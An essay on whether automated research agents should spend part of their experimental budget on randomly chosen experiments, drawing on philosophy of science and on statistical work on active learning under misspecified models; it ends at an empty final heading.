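# Should automated research agents reserve part of their budget for randomly chosen experiments?

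## What an automated research agent chooses, and what a random reserve would be

An automated research agent is an AI system that repeatedly proposes hypotheses, chooses experiments, runs them and updates its hypotheses. The idea is older than the language models that drive most such agents today. In the 2000s, a laboratory robot named Adam studied yeast genes. It represented rival hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish them, ran those experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King (2026), who helped build Adam, credits it in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* with being the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge this way.

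Agents now run the same cycle in several fields with little human direction. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, built an agent that takes a chemist's goal in ordinary language, writes the experimental campaign, supervises it and repairs it when something breaks. One campaign ran 23 experiments over five days on a reaction that takes place as pumps push the reagents through a small reactor. In psychology, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, gave their system a decision-making task, limits on the experiments it could run and two starting theories. Over five rounds it ran ten online studies on 250 people and rewrote its theories as the answers came in. Machine-learning research is even easier to automate because the experiments are computer programs, and *Automating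 the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes agents as already running them with no humans involved.

People still set the limits within which research agents work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) interprets laboratory results as evidence that agents can close parts of the research loop inside a bounded apparatus, but are still far from being general scientists that work unattended. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) find that the loop in biomedicine is "still often anecdotal" and expect scientists to keep choosing which experiments to pursue.

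Inside the boundaries, though, agents are taking over that choice. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) counts a physical loop as closed when the agent designs an experiment, runs it and uses the result, and the ordinary workflow needs no human decision to continue. A person may still watch or press the emergency stop. Earlier automated laboratories mostly handled samples, while a human judged whether a proposed experiment would be informative. In an agentic laboratory, as *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) points out, the agent has to make that judgement. One reason to hand it over is to save time. Möller and colleagues cite a catalysis campaign of 160 experiments in which human reasoning took 34.7 person-hours, compared with about one hour of reasoning by an agent that worked at twice the pace. According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), deciding what to run next is harder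 than running it, and a loop with no outside source of direction tends to settle into small refinements of its current best result.

One proposed remedy is a random reserve, a share of the experimental budget that must be spent on experiments chosen by a random number generator, regardless of the agent's theories.

### The loop, with 100 experiments and one reaction

Suppose an agent has 100 experiments to learn how the yield of a reaction depends on temperature. The equipment works from 20 to 120 °C, and everything else stays fixed. That range is the design space, meaning the set of experiments the agent could run, defined by the variables it can set and their limits. Each measurement has an error of about 2 percentage points.

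King breaks the work of a self-driving laboratory into a cycle of seven steps, which the agent here would follow. It writes down its current beliefs about the reaction, selects the next temperature, and translates that choice into instructions for the equipment, which heats the mixture. It then collects and analyses the product, updates its beliefs, and starts again.

Suppose the first ten measurements fall between 30 and 65 °C, and the yield climbs to about 70 percent near 62 °C. The agent proposes two bell-shaped curves that both peak at 62 °C. One falls equally fast on either side (a standard deviation of 12 °C), and the other falls more slowly on the hot side (16 °C). The ten measurements are not enough to distinguish the curves, because even at 65 °C their predictions differ by less than one percentage point.

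Suppose that, unknown to the agent, the catalyst changes form between 102 and 107 °C and the yield jumps back up to about 38 percent. Both curves predict almost no yield there. The agent has ninety experiments left, and what it learns depends on how it picks them.

### Ways to pick the next experiment

A hypothesis-driven experiment is one the agent chooses because of what a current theory, or a set of rival theories, predicts about it. The simplest form is confirmation, in which the agent measures where the theory's prediction is most certain. Here the agent would return to 62 °C to see the 70 percent again.

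A falsifying agent instead measures where it expects its theory to fail, so it needs a way to guess where that is. Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, trained a small neural network on the theory's errors so far and ran the next experiment where the predicted error was largest. With this method, an agent whose largest errors came near 45 °C would go back to 45 °C. The network has no error data above 65 °C, so its predictions there have little basis. A bolder agent could test 105 °C because both curves predict almost no yield there, but they predict almost none at 118 °C as well, and give no reason to try one before the other.

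With disagreement-based selection, the agent runs the experiment on which its rival models' predictions differ most. Adam worked this way, and so does the psychology system of Jagadish and colleagues, which looks for an experiment where its two current theories predict different results. The two temperature curves differ most at about 81 °C, by some 15 points, so the agent measures there, and one result probably settles which curve is better. Between 102 and 107 °C the curves differ by less than 3 points, so the agent has almost no reason to measure there.

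Expected information gain extends the idea from two rivals to everything the agent considers possible. For each candidate experiment, the agent lists the results its model allows, calculates how much each would reduce its uncertainty, and averages these reductions, weighted by the probability of each result. It then runs the experiment with the highest average. Statisticians value the method because it wastes few measurements. In the example, it also selects the hot slope near 80 °C, where the agent is most unsure how fast the yield falls. An experiment at 105 °C scores very low because every curve under consideration predicts nearly the same result. The agent's own model supplies every term in the calculation, including the list of possible results.

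Some rules ignore the yields altogether, such as space-filling designs, which spread experiments evenly over the design space. Musslick and colleagues tested a version they call novelty, which picks the point farthest from anything already measured. With measurements from 30 to 65 °C, that point is 120 °C. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, used a version that always measures the midpoint of the widest untested gap. It would choose 92.5 °C, then 78.75 and 106.25 °C, landing in the hidden band on its third try. Filling gaps is a very good search method when there is only one variable.

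Uniform random choice gives every temperature between 20 and 120 °C the same chance. Draws can fall close together, so the generator might return 97.3, then 41.8, then 99.0 °C. Random choice also works for options that are hard to measure on a scale. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), a commentary on a statistics blog, describes a hypothetical researcher who studies how well people read charts, puts aside all hunches, and draws at random which chart designs to compare, which judgement to ask for and what type of data to show. A human or an agent still has to specify the distribution. If the reaction did something remarkable at 140 °C, no draw from 20 to 120 °C would find it.

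These rules suit an agent meant to map the whole curve. Many self-driving laboratories are built only to find the highest yield, and commonly use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results and picks the next experiment by weighing its predicted yield and the uncertainty of that prediction. A hidden band at 38 percent would be of little use to them, since they already have 70 percent, but one at 90 percent would matter.

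### Two uses of chance

Scientists already use chance in experiments, but for a different purpose. Suppose the agent wants to know whether an additive raises the yield at 62 °C. It prepares twelve vials and uses a random number generator to choose which six receive the additive. If some places in the heating block run hotter than others, random assignment keeps them from systematically favoring either group, so the agent can attribute a clear gain to the additive. Medical trials assign patients to treatments at random for the same reason. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026), which asks agents to try hard to disprove their own claims, calls such randomized trials the clearest gold standard. The agent can shuffle the order in which it runs the vials for a similar reason.

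Random assignment happens within an experiment that has already been chosen. It makes the comparison at 62 °C trustworthy but has no bearing on why the agent was working at 62 °C. A random reserve uses chance to decide which experiment to run. An agent could randomize its vials perfectly for 100 experiments without ever moving away from the peak, or draw its temperatures at random and then test the additive carelessly at each one. The case for random assignment is strong and old, but it doesn't support choosing experiments at random, which needs its own evidence.

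### How a theory can look better than it is

The agent can change the height, centre and width of either bell curve, but the curve will still have one peak, while the reaction has two. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) define the term formally in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*. A model f(ξ, θ), where ξ stands for the settings of the experiment and θ for the adjustable parameters, is misspecified if no value of θ makes f match the true relationship. If the reaction had one peak and the curve had the wrong width, the model would only be badly estimated, and more data would correct it. Tang and colleagues list omitted variables and a class of models too simple for the truth among the common causes of misspecification.

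An agent built on a language model can write a new kind of equation at any time, so the set of models it can consider is never quite fixed. But it needs a reason to write one. As Cang explains, the usual methods for choosing among models penalise extra parameters until the data clearly depart from the simpler curve, and a second peak would add several parameters without improving the fit to any of the agent's measurements.

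Perceived error is how badly a theory fits the data the agent chose to collect, while actual error is how badly it predicts experiments drawn from the whole design space. Suppose the agent has spent its budget below 95 °C, and its final curve typically misses by 2 points everywhere except in the hidden band, where it misses by 38. Its perceived error is 2 points. The band takes up 5 percent of the range, so the actual error, as a root mean square, is √(0.95 × 2² + 0.05 × 38²), or about 8.7 points. The agent cannot calculate the actual error, because it has no measurements from the band and no evidence that it should take any.

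The worry behind the random reserve is that these two errors can diverge while every step looks sensible. The agent uses its theory to decide where to measure. It measures where the theory is at least roughly right, so the data fit. The good fit makes the agent more confident in the theory and more willing to use it to choose the next experiment. Tang and colleagues note that the learner relies on its model twice, once to fit the data and once to select them. Marina Dubova, a cognitive scientist who has simulated the process, calls it a "vicious cycle" in the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026). Real instruments do not break the cycle by themselves. A physical measurement is a stronger check than any self-assessment because it does not depend on the agent's confidence, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) adds that it can check only the part of the space the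 agent has swept.

The cycle is possible but not inevitable. Theory-driven experiments sometimes produce surprising results, and an agent that has settled the hot slope may run out of disagreements nearby and try experiments farther away.

### What the reserve would do, and what it would cost

Suppose the agent sets aside ten of its 100 experiments and draws their temperatures uniformly from 20 to 120 °C. These experiments could reveal what the theory misses. A draw inside the hidden band would return about 38 percent where the curves predict almost nothing, and the agent would have to explain the difference. The ten experiments could also test the theory fairly. If the agent records its prediction before each one, the average miss estimates the actual error, because the draws come from the whole design space and don't depend on the theory.

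Gap-filling could also do the first job, and in one dimension it would probably do it sooner. Random draws have a particular advantage for the second job, because known selection probabilities let the agent state what quantity its average miss estimates and how far off that estimate may be. Timing also matters. Many campaigns open with a few evenly spaced or random measurements before any theory exists. These can reveal a feature early, but they are a poor test of the final theory because the agent fitted the theory to them.

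Each of the ten draws has a 5 percent chance of landing in the band, so all ten miss it about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). When that happens, the reserve fails at both of its jobs, because the agent finds nothing and its fair test gives an error of about 2 points. If the theory were wrong over a fifth of the range, all ten draws would miss the error only about 11 percent of the time. A small reserve is therefore much better at exposing broad mistakes than narrow ones.

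Random experiments take the place of better-aimed ones. A random draw at 24 or 118 °C returns almost no yield, as every theory predicted, and the agent would have learned more about the curve from a measurement on the hot slope. When the theory is right, the random experiments are almost entirely wasted, but the loss can be modest. Uncertainty about a curve's parameters typically shrinks with the square root of the number of well-placed measurements, so even if ten random experiments added nothing to the estimate, running 90 aimed experiments instead of 100 would widen the agent's error bars by about 5 percent.

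A 10 percent random reserve is less likely to find a given feature when experiments are scarce. In a campaign like Möller and colleagues' 23 flow-chemistry experiments, the reserve would be about two experiments, which would have about a one in ten chance of finding a feature that covers 5 percent of the design space.

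## Philosophical arguments about letting theory choose experiments

Every random experiment takes the place of one that the agent had a reason to run. Some philosophers and scientists have argued that scientists learn little from experiments run without a reason. Others have argued that reasons drawn from current theory keep scientists from noticing what the theory leaves out. Both groups were writing about people, but most of their arguments apply equally to an agent with 100 experiments and two curves.

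### What defenders of theory want from an experiment

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, argued that confirmations of nearly any theory are easy to find if one looks for them. He traced this view to an exchange in Vienna in 1919, when he described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler. Adler had never seen the child but explained the case at once by his theory of inferiority feelings, citing his "thousandfold experience". Popper suspected that Adler had interpreted the earlier cases the same way. In Popper's view, a genuine test of a theory is an attempt to refute it, and agreement counts only when the theory made a risky prediction, one that people would not have expected without it. Einstein's theory made such a prediction, that stars near the sun would appear slightly shifted, and the eclipse photographs of 1919 would have refuted it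 if they had clearly shown no shift.

For Popper, then, the aim of an experiment is to put a theory at risk. By this rule, an agent should not keep returning to 62 °C just to see its 70 percent yield again. But the rule is less help in finding the hidden band at 105 °C. Most chemists would expect a low yield that far above the peak even without the agent's curves, so predicting one is hardly risky, and the rule gives no special reason to check it.

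In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist John Platt (1964) asked why molecular biology and high-energy physics were moving so much faster than other fields, and credited their systematic method of refuting hypotheses. Scientists in those fields listed alternative hypotheses, devised an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, ran it cleanly, and started again with whatever remained. For example, after James Watson and Francis Crick proposed the double helix, biologists asked whether its two strands stay together or separate when a cell divides, and Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl showed that they separate. Platt thought there was no faster way to explore the unknown. He accepted surveys and tables of measurements only as steps in this process, and suggested asking which hypothesis any proposed experiment could disprove. Disagreement-based selection, which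 the robot Adam used on yeast, is close to an automatic version of his method.

The method depends on a good list of hypotheses. Platt quotes the physicist Leo Szilard, who told a 1958 conference that if biologists stopped to think about how cells could make proteins, "there are only about 5 different ways, not 50". A few experiments will find the right answer if it is among the five, but otherwise they will pick out the best of five wrong ones. Platt recommended a precaution from the geologist Thomas Chamberlin, which was to consider several hypotheses at once so as not to become attached to one. That guards against favouritism but doesn't guarantee that the list contains the truth. The agent in the temperature example isn't attached to either of its two hypotheses, but both have a single peak.

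Platt's evidence is also thin. He picked two successful fields and credited their success to their habits of reasoning, but made no comparison that could show whether their subjects were easier to make progress in. *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?*, a later assessment, reports that the essay influenced fields from ecology to psychology but drew severe criticism for idealising the sciences it chose.

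Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, belongs to a movement that turned to studying experiment. Mayo (1994) writes in *The New Experimentalism, Topical Hypotheses, and Learning from Error* that philosophers had until then concentrated on theory almost to the exclusion of experiment. Her standard is the severe test, which a claim passes if it agrees with the result and would very probably have failed had it been false. The aim is to find out whether a particular error is present.

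The severity of a test depends on which error it is meant to detect. One measurement at 81 °C severely tests the claim that the yield falls equally fast on both sides of the peak, because the symmetric and asymmetric curves differ there by several times the measurement error. But it does not test the claim that there is only one peak. Random draws test that claim weakly. If a second peak covered 5 percent of the range, the agent would need 59 draws for a 95 percent chance of hitting it. Twenty evenly spaced measurements would be certain to hit it, so with only one variable to explore, Mayo's standard favours a grid over random draws.

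Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who admired Popper but thought science less orderly than Popper did, argued in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970) that scientists work within research programmes. A programme has a core of assumptions that its members protect and a plan for building successively better models on that core. Newton, for example, knew that his early models of the planets were false and already had a fair idea of how he would replace them. Members of a healthy programme follow the plan when they choose problems, and they note results that don't fit so they can deal with them later. They run experiments mainly to extend the programme to new facts.

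Lakatos also doubted that anyone can recognise a decisive experiment when it happens. In 1881 Albert Michelson tried to measure the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then believed carried light. He thought his result decided in favour of George Stokes's ether theory and against Augustin Fresnel's. Hendrik Lorentz then showed that Michelson had calculated an effect twice as large as Fresnel's theory predicted. Michelson and Edward Morley repeated the experiment in 1887, again found almost nothing, and again took this to count against Fresnel. By the late 1890s, after looking for an ether wind on mountain tops, Michelson had come to accept Fresnel's theory. Physicists came to see the 1887 experiment as the great refutation of the ether only about 25 years after it was done, once Einstein's programme had explained it. An agent can calculate where two equations disagree,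 but what the result means may depend on a theory that nobody has written yet.

An agent could meet the standards of Popper, Platt and Mayo and still have a poor picture of the reaction. Its measurement at 81 °C would let it reject one of the two curves, but the remaining curve would still miss the hidden band. This matters to a chemist who needs to predict the yield at any temperature, but not to a biologist who wants to know whether DNA strands separate, since ruling out one possibility fully answers the biologist's question.

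### Experiments with an expected answer

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, thought that scientists spend little of their time on the tests Popper admired. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes ordinary research as puzzle-solving. Scientists take the accepted theory for granted and work on problems it leads them to think are solvable. They can often predict the answer in detail, and the challenge is to obtain it. When a result falls outside the expected range, colleagues usually conclude that the researcher made a mistake. Kuhn argued directly against Popper in the Lakatos and Musgrave volume, writing that tests in ordinary research test the individual scientist rather than current theory.

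This problem could also affect a random reserve. An agent whose random draw lands in the hidden band could easily decide that the vial was contaminated and throw away a valid result.

Kuhn defended narrow research, arguing that ordinary, theory-bound work shows scientists which points of a theory to test and how. As an example of what can happen without it, he described eighteenth-century experimenters who measured electrical attraction with pan balances and got results that were neither consistent nor simple. Researchers paid these results little attention because they could not connect them to any theory of the time. Charles Coulomb later designed a better apparatus because he already had a theory and so knew what to look for. Unguided experiments may well produce true results that nobody can interpret.

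*Challenging Established Concepts* (Steinle, 2002) opens with a passage from 1935 in which the bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck described the same narrowing. Fleck wrote that experiments in a new field are poorly defined. They become sharper as the field matures, but they also stop being independent, because earlier experiments and decisions shape them. Eventually researchers no longer notice this influence.

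Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, criticizes the method of elimination itself. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of explanations that fitted the evidence of their day and that later scientists accepted. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. If scientists haven't thought of the true explanation, ruling out all but one of the explanations they have thought of proves little about the one that is left.

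A case that Lakatos discusses for another purpose illustrates the problem. In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Some elements, such as chlorine, did not fit, and for most of a century chemists purified their samples and improved their measurements to find out why. Prout's supporters and critics both assumed that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. But chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom that differ in weight and have the same chemistry. The chemist Frederick Soddy later compared the old measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

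In *Entering New Fields*, the historian and philosopher Friedrich Steinle argues that scientists already have another way to work, exploratory experimentation. They typically use it when they have no theory, or not even the concepts to state one. They vary the conditions one after another and look for regularities. Steinle's examples include André-Marie Ampère, who in 1820 was trying to find out how an electric current turns a magnetic needle. Franklin (2005) adds in *Exploratory Experiments* that exploring can be more efficient than testing one hypothesis at a time when instruments record many things at once, as some do in modern biology.

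Exploratory experimentation supports reserving part of a budget for experiments that aren't chosen by theory, but it gives little support to choosing them at random. Ampère's kind of exploration was methodical, and much closer to a space-filling design than to random sampling.

### The gorilla in the data

Biologists had a version of this argument in 2020 and 2021. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. They asked one group to test three hypotheses and report anything else they noticed, and asked the other group only what it concluded from the data. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a waving gorilla. The odds of finding it were 4.8 times higher in the group without hypotheses, though with 33 students the result was only just statistically significant (P = 0.034).

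Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, called the study misdirection of the kind magicians use, and pointed out that a gorilla has no bearing on a question about health. They argued more broadly that nobody explores without a hypothesis, since even a fishing expedition needs a net, and choosing the net involves a guess about the fish. Yanai and Lercher replied in *The data-hypothesis conversation*, accusing their critics of stretching the word "hypothesis" to cover every mental construct. They reserved the word for an idea that one sets out to test, and distinguished it from the background theory that every scientist brings.

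The two sides also disagreed about a real discovery. In 1979 physiologists recorded an electrical current in the heart that behaved so oddly they nicknamed it "funny". Yanai and Lercher cited it as a surprise that no hypothesis had anticipated. But their critics included Denis Noble, whose research group had studied the current. In a second reply, *Data bias* (2021), Felin, Koenderink and colleagues answered that the current was funny only by comparison with the model the group was using, because many other channels in cells do the same thing. They concluded that when a hypothesis blinds researchers, the remedy is a better hypothesis.

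Both accounts of the funny current can be right. The model predicted most of the current's behaviour but not the odd part, which nobody would have found strange without the model. Similarly, a yield of 38 percent at 105 °C is surprising only to an agent whose curves predicted almost no yield there, so a randomly chosen experiment is more useful to an agent with a definite theory than to one with none.

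The gorilla study is weak evidence for a random reserve, partly because it is small but mostly because it concerns analyzing data rather than choosing experiments. The students with hypotheses did not plot the data, but they could have done so later because every student had the full dataset. An agent that never measures above 95 °C will have no data from that range to plot.

### No choice is free of theory

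Felin and colleagues' objection also applies to random experiments. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, raised it in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, a response to simulations by Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman that favoured choosing experiments at random. Hullman argued that a researcher must already have some theory of what a space contains in order to sample it at random. Dubova agreed in the comments that perfectly theory-neutral experimentation is "probably unachievable".

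Popper had given a logical reason for this. No two events are exactly alike, so they count as repetitions only from some point of view. Popper (1962) illustrates this with puppies that sniffed a lighted cigarette, recoiled, and a few days later bounded away from a rolled piece of white paper because they saw it as the same situation. An agent that treats two vials at 62 °C as the same experiment has also decided that the day of the week and the batch of catalyst don't matter. These decisions fix the variables of the design space before the agent picks any experiment at random.

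The scale the agent uses to measure a variable matters as much. Suppose an experiment uses a drug dose between 1 and 1,000 milligrams. If the agent draws doses uniformly, about 90 percent of them will fall above 100, because 90 percent of the range lies there. If it draws uniformly on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase covers the same distance, about a third will fall between 1 and 10, a third between 10 and 100, and a third above 100. Both procedures are random, and neither relies on a theory about what the drug does.

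Now suppose the drug has an unexpected effect only at doses below 10. Ten uniform draws have about a 9 percent chance of including such a dose, while ten logarithmic draws have about a 98 percent chance. If the effect occurs only above 500, the logarithmic draws include such a dose about 65 percent of the time, and the uniform draws almost always do.

Even the theory's actual average error depends on whether doses are drawn uniformly or logarithmically. Suppose the theory typically misses by 2 points at most doses but by 38 points below 10. Over uniform draws, its root mean square error is √(0.991 × 2² + 0.009 × 38²), or about 4 points. Over logarithmic draws, it is √(⅔ × 2² + ⅓ × 38²), or 22 points. Neither figure shows how accurate the theory is unless the agent also reports the distribution of doses. Pharmacologists usually prefer the logarithmic scale because they know that drug effects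 tend to follow ratios of doses, so the choice of scale itself relies on theory.

Hullman's objection therefore refutes any claim that random experiments are neutral, but it doesn't rule out the reserve, because a theory can set the range of possible experiments without choosing which one to run. Chemistry and the limits of the equipment set the range of 20 to 120 °C, independently of the two bell curves. A uniform draw from that range can land at 105 °C, even though both curves predict the same uninteresting result there. In the terms of Yanai and Lercher's distinction, the reserve depends on background theory but not on the hypothesis under test.

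A commenter on Hullman's post described a dispute in which that difference mattered. Economists disagreed about whether people play games as Nash equilibrium predicts, meaning that each player's strategy is the best response to the others'. Believers found in experiments that it predicted very well and sceptics found that it predicted very badly, but each camp had chosen games that suited its view. Alvin Roth and colleagues then proposed testing the theory on randomly selected games. Somebody still had to define the set of games, but the definition did not favour the games either camp preferred. Hullman gives a similar case from psychology. Gerd Gigerenzer objected to studies of overconfidence that ask trick questions, such as whether Rome or New York is further south, and proposed sampling from all pairs of large cities instead.

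Randomly chosen experiments still cannot correct an assumption that determined which experiments were in the search space. If nineteenth-century chemists had chosen their purifications at random, they would still have chosen among chemical methods, none of which would have separated the two isotopes of chlorine.

### Mapping a whole space, and the charge of random walking

Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues have developed a research method based on explicit boundaries, which they call integrative experiment design. Their running example is whether groups outperform individuals. Decades of studies have produced conflicting results, which are hard to reconcile because each study varied different things. Almaatouq and colleagues propose that researchers write down the dimensions along which such experiments can differ, including the task, group size and members' skills, then sample experiments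 from this space and judge theories by how well they predict results across it. They are criticizing strong inference as psychologists have practised it, and they take up a complaint that the cognitive scientist Allen Newell made in 1973. Newell wrote that his colleagues were playing twenty questions with nature, settling one either-or question after another without the answers accumulating.

Several of the thirty-one commentaries published with the proposal objected that the possible experiments in social science have no natural limit, so a team could sample forever and cover very little. Others held that writing down the dimensions is already theoretical work, and that weak theory would produce a bad list. "Explore your experimental designs and theories before you exploit them!", a commentary by Dubova and colleagues, raised the opposite worry to Platt's. They argued that researchers in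 many fields do not yet know which experiments capture what they want to study, and that a large programme within one fixed space could commit them too early. An agent therefore needs, in addition to random draws, some way to add variables that its first description of the reaction left out, such as stirring speed.

Some scientists still argue that theory should choose experiments. *Breaking the barrier between theorists and experimentalists*, an essay in The Transmitter by a neuroscientist who wants more of Platt's method, criticizes "random walk science". The neuroscientist once reviewed a paper and could not tell which hypothesis the data bore on. The paper's first author replied on social media that scientists are supposed to measure things and then come up with hypotheses. According to the essay, scientists without a hypothesis choose their next experiment by habit, so it resembles their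 last one, and because everyone's habits differ, the field as a whole moves in effectively random directions and does not get far. The essay credits theory with experiments that nobody would otherwise have thought of, such as elaborate paths through a virtual-reality track that helped distinguish between two accounts of dopamine.

The phrase "random walk" describes a different procedure from the random reserve, because a random walk takes small steps from its current position. An agent that started at 62 °C and moved one degree up or down on each coin toss would typically be about 10 °C away after 100 experiments. Ten uniform draws between 20 and 120 °C would span about 80 °C on average. The draws also do not depend on where the agent has been, and research by habit lacks this independence, according to the essay.

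The essay's deeper objection, that facts collected without a question rarely add up, applies to random experiments if the agent only files the results. It applies much less if the agent records its theory's prediction before each experiment. The agent can then answer Platt's question of what experiment could disprove its hypothesis, because a random experiment could disprove the claim that the theory holds throughout the design space. The experiments Platt would choose seldom test that claim.

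### What argument can settle

Some of these disputes can be settled without more data. The dose example shows that random choice involves assumptions, and the range of temperatures shows that those assumptions need not include the hypothesis under test. A theory can also be badly wrong elsewhere even after its rival is eliminated. Whoever sets an agent's task decides whether it should aim to eliminate rivals or to predict well everywhere. One commenter on Hullman's post defended letting theory choose experiments, arguing that scientists want useful accuracy and can do without accuracy about uninteresting parts of the world.

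The case for spending part of a budget on random experiments depends on factual questions that philosophers mostly illustrate with well-chosen episodes. These questions are how often the truth is missing from an agent's list of hypotheses, whether the resulting errors are broad enough for a few random draws to find, what the agent does with a result that doesn't fit, and how often theory-driven experiments produce such results anyway. In a comment on Hullman's post, Dubova said that scholars had defended strategies such as falsification only verbally. Statisticians can at least work out what happens when a learner fits a wrong model to data that the same model selected.

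## What statistics shows about data chosen by a wrong model

A model that chooses its own data can need far fewer experiments than random selection if it is the right kind of model for the problem. Suppose a chemist wants to find the threshold concentration, on a scale from 0 to 1, below which crystals never form and above which they always do. If there are no measurement errors, the best plan is to test 0.5, then the middle of whichever half still contains the threshold, and so on. Each test halves the interval, so ten tests shrink it to 1/1,024 of the range. If the chemist picks concentrations at random, the nearest test on either side of the threshold is typically about 1/n away after n draws, so locating the threshold to one part in 1,000 takes roughly 1,000 draws. Most of the later draws are useless because they land outside the interval that still contains the threshold. Once that interval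 is down to 1/32 of the range, only about one random draw in 32 lands inside it.

Halving is a simple case of active learning, the machine-learning term for methods in which the learner chooses the data points it will be given. It also follows from maximising expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956. For an experiment ξ, the formula is

EIG(ξ) = E_{p(y | ξ)} [ H(p(θ)) − H(p(θ | y, ξ)) ]

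Here θ is what the agent wants to learn, in this case the threshold, and y is a possible result of the experiment. The agent's current belief is p(θ), a probability for every possible threshold, and p(θ | y, ξ) is the updated belief after result y, given by Bayes' rule. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In bits, it is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers needed to settle θ. The brackets hold the uncertainty that result y would remove, and E averages this over possible results, weighted by their probabilities p(y | ξ). The agent's model, p(y | θ, ξ), gives the chance of each result for each value of θ. The agent averages these chances over its current belief about θ to get p(y | ξ).

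With 1,000 equally likely positions for the threshold, the entropy is just under 10 bits. A test at 0.5 removes 1 bit whatever the result. A test at 0.1 removes only 0.47 bits on average, because the chemist already expects no crystals. No yes-or-no test can remove more than 1 bit on average, so at least ten tests are needed to guarantee finding the threshold.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) calls the calculation fragile because every term comes from the agent's own model. A wrong model can make an experiment look highly informative when it isn't, or hide a useful one like the measurement at 105 °C.

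### A search that settles on the wrong threshold

The halving search fails badly if crystals form over two separate ranges, say from 0.2 to 0.45 and above 0.55. The chemist, still assuming one threshold, tests 0.5, sees no crystals and concludes that the threshold is higher. Tests at 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625 give crystals, a test at 0.531 gives none, and the search closes in on 0.55. Every result fits a single threshold, so the perceived error is zero. The actual error is 25 percent, because the chemist expects no crystals between 0.2 and 0.45. A threshold at 0.2 would have been wrong only between 0.45 and 0.55, which is 10 percent of the range.

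More halving doesn't help, because each new test is even closer to 0.55. Forty random tests would include about ten between 0.2 and 0.45. The chemist would then see that no single threshold fits the results, and the one with the fewest mistakes would lie near 0.2.

The computer scientists Sanjoy Dasgupta and Daniel Hsu described this problem in 2008 and called it sampling bias. In their example, the data lie on a line and the learner keeps asking about points near its current threshold. Its data stop representing the range over which its answer has to hold, and even unlimited data of the same kind will not correct the error. In their remedy, the learner sorts the points into clusters, asks about random points within each cluster, and splits the clusters that give mixed answers.

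### A straight line fitted to a parabola

In a second example, which can be calculated exactly, the true relationship is y = x² for x between −1 and 1, and the agent fits a straight line, y = a + bx. It has 40 measurements, each with a typical error of 0.1.

If the true relationship were a line, the best design would put 20 measurements at each end. The uncertainty in the slope is σ/√(nm), where σ is the measurement error, n the number of measurements and m the average of x² over them. m is 1 when all the points are at the ends and 1/3 when they are spread uniformly, so the uniform design needs three times as many measurements to estimate the slope equally well.

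An agent that maximises expected information gain would make the same choice. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) shows that for a linear model with known noise, the most informative experiment is the one whose result the agent can predict least precisely. For a line, that experiment is always at one of the ends. The paper also shows that the calculation doesn't use the results of earlier experiments. The agent could therefore choose all 40 experiments before running the first.

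At both ends the true value is 1, so the agent fits the flat line y = 1. Its perceived error is zero apart from noise. Its actual mean squared error over the whole range is

½ ∫ (x² − 1)² dx = 1/5 − 2/3 + 1 = 8/15

which is a typical miss of 0.73. In the middle, where the truth is 0, the line is wrong by 1.

With measurements spread uniformly at random, the fitted line is close to y = 1/3, the average of x². Its actual mean squared error is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, six times smaller than before, and its typical miss is 0.30. Forty random points are never perfectly spread, which raises the squared error from 0.089 to about 0.095 on average, but an even grid avoids most of this increase. The fit looks worse to the agent, however, because its line now misses its own data by 0.30 as well. If two agents compared only how well their theories fitted their own data, the much worse theory would look better.

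### Bias against variance

The statisticians George Box and Norman Draper took up this conflict in the 1950s. Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, split the average squared error of a fitted curve into variance, which comes from noisy measurements, and bias, which comes from a model of the wrong shape. Let the truth be y = cx², so that c measures how curved it is, and place the measurements symmetrically about zero. The average squared error of the fitted line is then

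(σ²/n)(1 + 1/(3m)) + c²[(m − 1/3)² + 4/45]

The first term is variance, which shrinks as the measurements move outward and m grows. The second is bias, which is smallest when m is 1/3, the value for a uniform spread.

In the example, moving all the measurements to the ends reduces the variance from 0.00050 to 0.00033 but raises the squared bias by 0.44, more than 2,000 times the reduction in variance. The ends would be better only if the curvature c were below about 0.02. Forty random measurements would not reliably reveal a curvature much below 0.1, so measuring only at the ends can increase the agent's error even when the curvature is too slight for it to detect.

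Box and Draper concluded that in typical cases, where both kinds of error are present, the best design is nearly the one you would choose if you ignored variance. This is a strong argument against placing every experiment where the current model predicts it will be most useful, but a weaker one for randomness, because the formula depends only on m. Twenty measurements at −0.58 and twenty at 0.58 also give m = 1/3 and the same line as a uniform spread.

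### Noticing that the model is wrong

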